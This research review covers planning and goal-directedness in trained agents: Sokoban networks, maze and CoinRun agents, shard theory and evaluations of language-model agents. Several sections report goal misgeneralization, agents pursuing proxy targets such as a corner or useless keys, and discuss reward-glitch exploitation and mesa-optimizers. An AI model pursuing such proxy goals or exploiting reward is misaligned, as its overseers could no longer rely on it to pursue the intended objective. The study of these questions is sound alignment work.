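The evidence is 1 after a win on the pink screen or a failure on the blue one, and −1 after the reverse. The network chooses X when the activity is above zero and Y when it is below. For example, a network with an activity of 0.2 chooses X. If a rare transition then takes it to the blue screen and it wins, the activity becomes 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.28, and the network chooses Y next. It has learned from the win, although its weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have not changed.

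The real network had 48 units of a more complex kind, and training set their weights. In each game of ten trials, one screen gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, with the better screen picked at random. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network performed no better than chance.

Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because a slow learning process that changes the weights produces a fast one that runs in the network's activity. The fast process can behave differently from the slow one. In another game, nine options gave 1 point each and one gave 5. An eleventh gave at most 1 point, but the amount revealed which option was worth 5. The trained network tried the eleventh option first, giving up some immediate reward for the information, and then chose the 5-point option.

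There is some evidence for two such processes in animals. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports that mice needed changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex to improve from session to session at a task in which the better option kept switching. Expert mice did not need such changes to keep learning from trial to trial.

None of this shows that the network in the two-step experiment was planning. The single unit described above works like one of the agents that Akam and colleagues simulated. That agent tracks which place is better and has a fixed response to each possibility, without ever predicting where X leads. A fixed response would have worked well for the network because the common and rare transitions stayed the same in every game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

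Later work on the task has the same ambiguity. In *Been There, Done That* (2018), a network that could also recall past episodes learned to use them as a planner would, alongside simpler strategies. Researchers have to look at what happens inside a network to find out whether it works out consequences before it acts.

### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing it off, earned 10 for finishing, and lost 0.01 with every step.

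Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, information passes through all three layers three times, and the stored numbers carry over to the next move. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. After 250 million steps of model-free training, it solved 97.3 percent of puzzles it had not seen.

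Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal activity. Each probe used the 32 numbers stored for one square. One kind predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both kinds could also predict that the event would never happen.

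A probe might compute the answer itself rather than read it from the network, so the researchers compared these probes with others given only the board. They scored both kinds from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises false alarms and misses. With a 3-by-3 patch of squares as input, probes on the network's middle layer scored 0.93 to 0.94 for the four directions of box pushes, while probes on the board scored 0.40 to 0.42. The network evidently held information about future pushes that a simple formula could not extract from the nearby squares of the board.

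The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming moves, such as left, left, up. Probes for the moves one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network seems to represent its plan as routes on a map, without a list of when to make each move.

### Watching a plan form

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes. Over successive passes, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, with several growing at once. Some early routes were bad. In one puzzle, the shortest route appeared at first, but it took a box down a corridor where the box would have cut the player off from another box. A longer route soon replaced it.

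If the network is searching for a route, extra time should help. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 extra passes before its first move. Over those passes, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately. With the extra time, it also solved more puzzles from two sets harder than those it had trained on.

They then built puzzles with a trap. A box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target earned an immediate point but sealed off another box and target at the far end. The longer the corridor, the more time the network needed:

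| Length of corridor, in squares | Extra steps needed to solve at least half the puzzles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The hasty push resembles the errors people made when Hardwick and colleagues gave them too little time to prepare the right key press. The decoded plans suggest that it came from an unfinished search, though an observer might well call it a habit of pushing boxes onto nearby targets. The network was still extending a route back from the far end of the corridor, and the push stayed in the plan until that route reached the corridor's entrance. An unfinished search can therefore produce the same error as a habit, and in both cases more time removes the error.

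### Steering the network by editing its plan

A probe might find information that the network stores but does not use. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the network did. A probe has a set of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding them to the numbers stored for a square pushes the square towards that answer:

new numbers at a square = old numbers + probe's weights for the chosen answer

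In one set of 200 puzzles, the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and the unedited network took the short one. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short path and a direction to the first square of the long one. In another 200 puzzles, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the network took the longer way and still solved the puzzle. For comparison, they also made random edits of similar size.

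| Layer edited | Player takes longer path: probe edit | Random edit | Box takes longer route: probe edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strongest for the player's path and for box routes in the third layer. The success of random edits on the player's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them also worked well. Leaving out the "never" edits made steering less successful, particularly for the player's path, so much of the effect came from closing the short path.

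Disruption alone cannot explain the results, because edits could also improve the network's play. Without extra time, the network solved none of a second set of 200 corridor puzzles. When the researchers' edits added a step into the corridor, or a push that moved the box out of the way, it solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed.

They also tested versions of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode also gained more from five extra steps at the start of a game. This fits the idea that the extra time helps by improving the plans. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, since many abilities improve together early in training, but the edits show more directly that the plans affect behaviour.

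### How the weights extend a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network of the same design, trained for 2 billion steps, builds a route. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers per square, which amounts to 96 maps of the board. The researchers could read many of these maps directly, without a probe. For example, one might be active wherever the player will push a box to the right. They classed 59 of the 96 as maps of future paths. Erasing what these maps had carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing only 37 of the path maps, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3 percent.

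A box pushed right moves one square right, and the network's weights reflect this by spreading activity in a "push right" map from each square to the next. Similar weights extend routes backwards from targets. A wall produces negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the route, weakening it until an alternative can take over. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a transition model, which is knowledge of how each action changes the board. They found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

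We therefore cannot conclude that an agent acts from habit or cached values just because it was trained model-free. Sokoban is hard to play well without anticipating consequences, and this network learned to anticipate them from reward alone. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during a game, the decoded plan changed to go around it. A learner with only a stored value for each push could not have found the detour without further experience.

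### Shortcuts inside the planner

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it does not compare their lengths. Routes normally grow at a steady pace, so the shorter one connects first and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route. With three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

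This is a heuristic, but the process it is part of still depends on where each push would take the box. Some of the network's other choices are harder to explain. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses for no good reason. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

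The network's planning also weakens outside its training conditions, which were boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. It could solve a type of zigzag puzzle on boards up to 15 by 15, but on larger boards the activity along a route faded before the route was complete. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve such puzzles on boards up to 25 by 25. Its method could therefore work on larger boards, but its original weights were only strong enough for distances like those in training.

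Taufeeque and colleagues also question the use of probes. When they tried to change a single move, edits based on earlier probes for the player's movements succeeded 20.7 percent of the time, while edits to the maps themselves succeeded 53.2 percent. For box movements, the rates were close, at 82.5 and 86.3 percent. They conclude that a probe also gives weight to activity that merely accompanies the plan. The low figure for single moves shows that a probe can predict behaviour well without isolating its cause, but it does not overturn the result of Bush and colleagues, who steered whole routes in a different network and repeated their edits at every step.

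The network also seems to have learned when to take more time. In earlier work, Taufeeque and another group of colleagues found that it often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. It loses 0.1 points with each step, so it gives up a little reward for time to compute, much as the deliberating rat does in Keramati and colleagues' model. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes learning how to think from learning when to think, and the pauses suggest that this network learned both to some extent.

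### Other networks and other tasks

Sokoban favours this kind of planning because careless moves have serious consequences and there are obvious places to start a search. The network's design also helps because its layers have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues therefore examined a more ordinary network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Its plans for boxes became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the player up to about the sixteenth, as if each block refined the plans from the one before. They also report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

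Evidence from larger networks is narrower. Bush and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not examine whether it could plan more generally. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), model-free agents with a few hundred recurrent units searched for food in an open-ended world. They returned to places they had visited and explored where they were uncertain, as researchers would expect of agents with a model. This behaviour could also come from simpler strategies, as the two-step task showed, so it is weaker evidence of planning than finding that editing an agent's plan changes what it does.

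### What the plans are for

The Sokoban experiments mainly provide evidence about the belief criterion for goal-directed action. The network's moves depend on something that works like knowledge of where those moves lead. Neither study tested the desire criterion by making a box on a target worthless.

There is reason to doubt that the Sokoban network would pass such a test. The network in the two-step experiment received its rewards as an input, so it could adjust when they changed. The Sokoban network's only input, as Bush and colleagues describe it, is the board. If the researchers began deducting points for boxes on targets after training, the network would receive no sign of the change and would presumably go on solving puzzles. Bush and colleagues also showed it boards without the player, where no plan could be carried out. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, though some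 later vanished.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The description fits the network's search for routes, but its goal may be a fixed response to boxes and targets. If so, the network would resemble the people in Cushman and Morris's experiment, who seemed to choose a goal because it had been rewarded and then planned how to reach it.

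The network can also stick with a plan after a better one becomes available. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, it took the new route in some puzzles but kept to the old one in others. The researchers suggest it may treat some plans as complete and stop searching. Holton's volunteers were similarly slow to respond when the alternatives to their chosen goal improved. The Sokoban examples come from a few hand-built puzzles, so they do not show how often this happens.

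Sokoban is also a poor test of whether a network's goals are unified, because pushing each box onto a target is part of the same goal, and the network never has to weigh that goal against a different kind.

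## A maze-running network with more than one goal, and shard theory

A maze game can make a player choose between two kinds of target, which Sokoban never does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used model-free training to teach networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the game. The cheese was always in or near the top-right corner during training, but it could be anywhere in the maze during testing.

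A network trained only on mazes with the cheese exactly in the corner ignored cheese placed elsewhere and ran to the corner, though it could still find its way through new mazes. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

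To make the definition exact, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. Either the agent was seeking some reward, or it was following a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward is low in the new environment and, on average,

P(path | an agent seeking some reward) > P(path | a rule with no aim)

Each side averages over many possible rewards or rules. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so the researchers tried it only in a small grid world. For an agent that kept going to the goal's old position, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was seeking something. For an agent that had memorised one route and wandered aimlessly from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07.

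This is a weaker notion of a goal than the one in devaluation research. In this sense, a rat that walks by habit to where food used to be would probably count as seeking that place.

Another of their games comes closer to a devaluation test. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but only the chests earn points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It collected keys it had no use for, much as an overtrained rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants. Unlike the rat, the agent had not experienced the outcome as worthless before the test.

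### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to run mazes. During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is outside that area, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

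The researchers selected mazes in which the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner at what they call a decision square. In these mazes the network reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. They could predict the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy from three features:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
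- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance increased. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They put particular weight on the straight-line distance. The mouse can't walk through walls, so once the number of steps is known, the straight-line distance adds no information about how soon it can reach the cheese. If that distance still matters, seeing cheese nearby may trigger the pursuit.

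The evidence for this feature is modest. Without it, accuracy falls only to 81.7 percent. When the researchers compared 13 of the networks, the other two features worked in the expected direction in all 13, but this one did in only nine.

### Changing where the network registers cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry some other information.

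Changing a single number could redirect the network. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure their control, they calculated a typical probability per step along the direct route to a target:

probability per step = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the network's probabilities of making each correct move. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, their average was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These edits control the mouse only loosely, since at 0.647 per step it would follow a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1 percent of the time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

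The researchers also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. The network then often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A different edit drew it more strongly towards the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two targets at least partly separately.

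These edits change where the network registers cheese, or whether it registers any, but not the value of reaching it. The experiments therefore show flexible steering towards a target, which is relevant to the belief criterion for goal-directed action, but they do not test the desire criterion. The network's only input is a picture of the maze, so, like the Sokoban network, it would presumably behave the same way if reaching its target began to reduce its score.

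### One trade-off or several goals?

A network with a single, fixed set of priorities could also go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Suppose it values both targets but discounts them by distance:

value of a target = worth × 0.95^(steps to reach it)

Suppose the cheese is worth 10 and the corner 6, and each step of distance reduces those values by 5%. A corner ten steps away is then worth 3.6. Cheese five steps away is worth 7.7, so the network goes to the cheese. Cheese 25 steps away is worth 2.8, so it goes to the corner. An observer could predict these choices from distance alone, although the network's priorities never changed. Predicting the choice from features of the maze is therefore not enough to show that the network has several goals.

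Some results count against this simple trade-off, which implies that a longer walk to the corner should make the network more likely to choose the cheese. When Mini and colleagues predicted the choice from the length of that walk alone, they were right 70.9 percent of the time, slightly less than if they had always guessed cheese. This is weak evidence, because a feature can affect the odds without often changing which outcome is more likely. The distance between the cheese and the corner was a better predictor, at 77 percent, even though under the trade-off it should not matter once the lengths of both walks are fixed.

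A more complicated trade-off could account for this. Perhaps cheese counts for less the further it is from where cheese used to be. The network would then be consistently applying one rather odd priority, cheese near the top right.

Researchers could decide between the two readings by keeping the distances the same and changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls. If the network then stopped pursuing the cheese at a different distance, a fixed trade-off between distance and location could not explain the change. Mini and colleagues varied the layout of the choice but did not run this test. Their results fit context-dependent goals well but do not rule out a single set of priorities.

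### What later work adds

Later studies have mostly examined how training leads agents to pursue a substitute for the intended goal, and how to prevent this. Much of this work uses CoinRun, a game where the agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the far right, the agents later ran past coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

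*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever the coins appeared. In the mazes, however, Langosco and colleagues found that location continued to influence the networks until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

An agent can also reach a target without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a baseline that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent did only 3.63 percent better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. At one point it got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

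The same problem arises when agents choose between objects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this choice in simpler mazes, where trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random agent took 96. Even the random agent usually reached an object before time ran out, so the study plots each agent's preferences against its capabilities.

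*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to a version of the cheese maze and proposes a different training objective. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. Minimax training aims to make the largest such gap as small as possible. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes should strongly affect training even if they are rare.

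### How reward is said to build shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in 2022. Turner later supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, so its interpretation of the maze network comes partly from an advocate of the theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, describes shards as influences on decisions, created by rewarding events and activated in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

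Another standard example is a baby who drinks juice. At first, the sweet taste strengthens only grabbing a pouch already in view. As the baby learns more about the world, the same reward strengthens crawling towards the pouch, and later looking for it in another room. The resulting juice shard responds to the baby's idea of juice, wherever the juice is. The theory holds that shards mostly concern things in a person's model of the world, not raw sensations or reward itself.

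Several shards can be active at once. The theory describes them as bidding for plans, which means that each one makes some plans more likely, in ways that led to reward in the past. A shard need not do any planning itself. The theory does not specify how the bids combine, but a simple version would be

support for a plan = sum over shards of (activation × support from that shard)

Suppose a baby is playing with its grandmother. The company shard has an activation of 0.8 and gives 3 points of support to staying with her. The juice shard gives 5 points to fetching juice, but with no juice in sight its activation is only 0.1. Multiplying support by activation, staying wins by 2.4 to 0.5. If a pouch comes into view and raises the juice shard's activation to 0.9, fetching juice wins by 4.5 to 2.4. If the baby already knew where the juice was and could get it just as easily, a fixed trade-off between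 company and juice would not change when the pouch came into view.

A shard can be a reflex, much like a habit, but it can also favor a plan because of what the plan would achieve. For example, a baby who learns that the pouch now holds vinegar might stop reaching for it at once. The theory therefore allows an action to depend on how much its outcome is worth now. Its main claim is that a person's actions don't all serve one set of goals.

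### What the theory predicts

If the theory is right, people should often be inconsistent in ways that depend on their surroundings. *Shard Theory*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that negotiation between shards could explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values.

The theory also predicts that trained agents will usually not aim at reward itself. Reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing and thinking at the time, so the agent may come to pursue those things instead. Similarly, a person can refuse cocaine because they know it would be rewarding enough to change what they want. The maze and coin networks fit this prediction because they learned to pursue places that had only coincided with reward during training.

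Early experience should matter a great deal, because an agent's first shards affect what it does next, and so which of its actions earn reward. Shard theorists sometimes add that the network's design matters much less, so that two large networks of different kinds should develop similar values if they have the same experiences in the same order.

*Shard Theory*, an early overview, says the theory aims to explain how the pattern of rewards relates to the values an agent learns. Advocates hope to use that relationship to choose a training schedule that reliably produces the values they want. On this view, goal misgeneralization does no harm if the designers can predict and approve of the values the agent learns, even if those values don't match its reward.

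Shard theory predicts that shards which plan ahead will gain influence over those that only react. A person's concern for health may lead them to avoid the sweet shop, where their liking for sweets would take over. The liking is then no longer rewarded, so it weakens. An agent could thus start with many context-bound drives and become more unified over time.

The maze network offers little evidence about these last predictions. Mini and colleagues studied the network after training and did not examine whether it had a planner that its drives could influence.

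### Is a shard too easy to find?

Nobody has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. The 11 cheese channels might be part of a cheese shard, but there is no agreed way to tell. Critics could make the same complaint about shard theory that Wood et al. make about the claim that every action has a goal, because whenever someone does something unexpected, a defender can propose another shard.

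Shard theorists reply that a shard must come from past rewards in similar situations, so a strong drive with no such history would count against the theory. This makes the theory testable in agents whose whole training is recorded, but much less testable in people.

Another objection to shard theory is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. In a narrow environment, pursuing any of many other goals works as well as pursuing reward. As tasks become more varied, fewer of those goals work on all of them, and an agent that seeks reward directly should have the advantage. Shard theorists answer that training can strengthen only what an agent has done. If a game has a glitch worth a million points that takes 300 exact moves to trigger, an agent that never stumbles on it will never learn to exploit it.

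The CoinRun results support part of the objection, since more variety removed the tendency to run past the coin. But collecting the coin still coincided with earning reward, so the results do not show whether the improved agents were seeking coins or reward.

### Learning without reward, and inherited differences

An objection from neuroscience is that people don't learn only through conditioning by reward. They also imitate others and act on what others tell them, so someone who has never been ill from a food may avoid it because a friend warned them. People can also direct their attention deliberately. A dieter may start to reach for juice, remember the diet and pour water instead.

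The theory can partly accommodate both. Under the theory, people learn a model of the world by prediction as well as by reward, so a friend's warning could change that model and activate an existing concern for health. The dieter's second thought could be a bid from the same concern. But if every second thought counts as a bid from some shard, the theory explains little about why deliberate control sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

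Sudden changes of mind pose a similar difficulty for shard theory. A person who has enjoyed pork for years may give it up after hearing an argument that pigs are sentient, yet a newly formed shard should be too weak to overcome the old one. The best reply is probably that the argument connects pork to another old shard, such as an aversion to killing. This reply works when a suitable older value exists, but it is less convincing when someone adopts a whole ideology within months.

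A commenter on *shard theory is it true for humans* accepts the theory as an account of very basic reinforcement learners, but leaves open whether larger systems acting over longer periods might develop higher-level goals.

Critics also cite twin studies, which find that differences in people's political, religious and moral values are partly heritable. They take this as evidence against a theory in which experience builds values from a few simple rewards. They add that the heritability of many traits rises with age, whereas it should fall if learning gradually replaced genetic influence.

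Shard theorists respond that genes can influence values through the reward system. If one child finds company slightly more rewarding than another does, years of learning can turn that difference into a large one. Similarly, a new artificial agent acts almost at random, and its behaviour comes to reflect its reward function only as training proceeds. But shard theorists doubt that genes can specify an attitude to a learned idea such as death, because nothing in the genome indicates where in the brain that idea will form. Critics answer that evolution can keep any genetic variant that happens to produce useful fears in a normal environment, without the genome having to specify that location.

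Heritability cannot settle this dispute. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, point out that it is a correlation and does not measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture. It is also little help in judging whether a person's goals are unified, because a person could inherit a tendency towards one settled set of priorities or towards several that each appear around different people.

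### Can reflection merge the shards?

Some people who accept much of shard theory argue that an intelligent agent will not remain a collection of contextual drives. Suppose a woman camping in a forest feels alarmed whenever she hears crunching at night. If she thinks about why, she may conclude that the alarm protects her from ambush by predators. She can then act on that purpose in situations that would never have triggered the alarm, for example by camping away from a noisy waterfall so that she can hear predators approaching.

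She can repeat the process. Avoiding ambush and fleeing from fights she can't win both help keep her alive, so she may adopt survival as a broader goal. If she keeps doing this, she may eventually combine all her drives into a single goal. According to the argument, training should favour agents that do this, because a general goal can guide them in places where their old responses no longer work.

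Turning drives into goals requires interpretation, and the same drives can lead to different goals. Someone brought up not to lie may decide that honesty matters in itself, or that it matters only because lies usually hurt people. Someone afraid of spiders may decide that they value avoiding spiders, or may try to get rid of the fear. The combined goal could also be a list of separate things with a rate of exchange between them, which would still count as unified as long as the rate stayed the same across situations.

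It is also unclear what would cause the shards to merge. If a general planner controls the process, it may override shards that do not fit. If the shards control the planner, each may direct it only toward its own goal, and the agent could reason well in every situation without ever reconciling those goals. People sometimes reflect and sometimes act on impulse, so their behavior does not clearly support either view.

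The maze network has no obvious way to reflect like this. It is not recurrent, so it cannot review its past choices for a common purpose. Language-model agents can at least write down their reasons and reread them.

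## Language-model agents: narrow dispositions and broad ones

The networks that ran mazes and solved Sokoban puzzles learned only from reward. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its weights until it is good at predicting each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before. They then train it on example conversations and with rewards for good answers. To make the model an agent, they connect it to a program that describes a situation in words, carries out the action the model writes in reply, and reports the result.

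A language-model agent often gets its goal from the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Anyone can tell it in a sentence that a box on a target has become worthless, which was impossible with the Sokoban network because it saw only the board. But the model also has associations from its initial training text, such as that keys are useful in games, and dispositions from later training, such as refusing certain requests. Either may conflict with the prompt, and the conflict may be stronger in some settings than in others.

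### A route through a grid of text

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, on square grids drawn in text symbols. The model saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time, with instructions to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Walls also made the task harder, with the share of optimal moves falling from 100 percent on open grids to 66.6 percent on the most maze-like ones.

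The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them by a quarter turn, swapped the start with the goal, or exchanged rows and columns, all of which left the difficulty the same. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected how often the model reached the goal or chose the best move (p-values from 0.179 to 0.949). Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But the test may not detect every such feature. An agent that favoured the top-right corner, like the maze-running mouse, would do better on some grids and worse on others. If the goals were scattered evenly to begin with, those differences would cancel out in the average.

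In other grids, the researchers added a key. Sometimes the model needed it to open a door on the way to the goal, and sometimes it was useless.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, so the key is needed | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
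| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

When the model had to fetch the key as an intermediate goal, 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal. It picked up the key much less often when there was no door, as a goal-directed agent should. Even then, 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Some of that could be chance, since one or two of the four possible steps usually lead closer to any given square. When two routes were equally short, it tended to take the one with the key. This did little harm, as the difference of about four successes in a hundred runs could easily be chance.

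The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests also collected keys it could not use, but in training every key had helped it open a chest and earn a reward. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always suppress this association. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before it could open a door. Running the same grids without that explanation would help show how much of the attraction to keys came from training.

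### Before and after the model reasons

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues recorded its internal activity just before and just after this reasoning, and trained probes to predict what each square of the grid contained. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network probe correctly predicted about 75.7 percent of the squares, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The model's activity therefore seems to contain this information in a form that a linear probe cannot easily read, although a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself.

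The decoded maps were blurred. The probe labelled the goal's square correctly 83 to 99 percent of the time and the agent's square 72 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best single guess averaged less than two steps from the right place, even on the largest grids. It captured little detail about the walls.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 percent, but its next move became easier to predict. A probe that tried to predict the next ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better using activity from before the reasoning, though it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time. Guessing would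 succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but assuming that routes tend to run straight would also beat guessing. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a rough overview of the grid towards the immediate choice.

The maps offer some evidence on the belief criterion. A person who takes a wrong turn because they misremember the streets may still be trying to get home. Similarly, on average 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. But about 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded map, so the decoded map is evidently an imperfect copy of whatever the model was using.

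Editing the activity gave weaker results than in the Sokoban and maze networks. The researchers took activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted it while the model was working on the original grid. Inserting it in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but inserting it in all layers at once did. When the two grids called for the same move, the model still made that move in all 144 trials, so the edit had not simply disrupted its processing. But inserting activity in all layers replaces everything the model has computed about the grid's symbols, which is close to showing it a different grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether the plans that the probes decoded guide the model's moves.

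Arghal and colleagues had also planned to test agents on grids that were partly hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and the stronger GPT-5.1 did the same. The researchers attributed this to a lack of skill and abandoned the test, because the movements of an agent that cannot find its way reveal little about its goal.

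### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had earlier tried to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

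A score of 1 means the model does as well as its skills allow, even if that is not very well. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and a model with its skills should reach 18. If it builds towers of 17 centimetres, its score is 2/3.

To estimate what a model should achieve, the researchers tested its skills one at a time and simulated how well it would do if it used them all. The tower task relied on estimating a block's height. Each measurement was typically off by about 10 percent, but the model could measure as often as it liked. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the model also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

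Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: two Claude models (3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku), three GPT models (4o, 4 Turbo and 3.5 Turbo) and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash). Newer models have since superseded all of them. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower.

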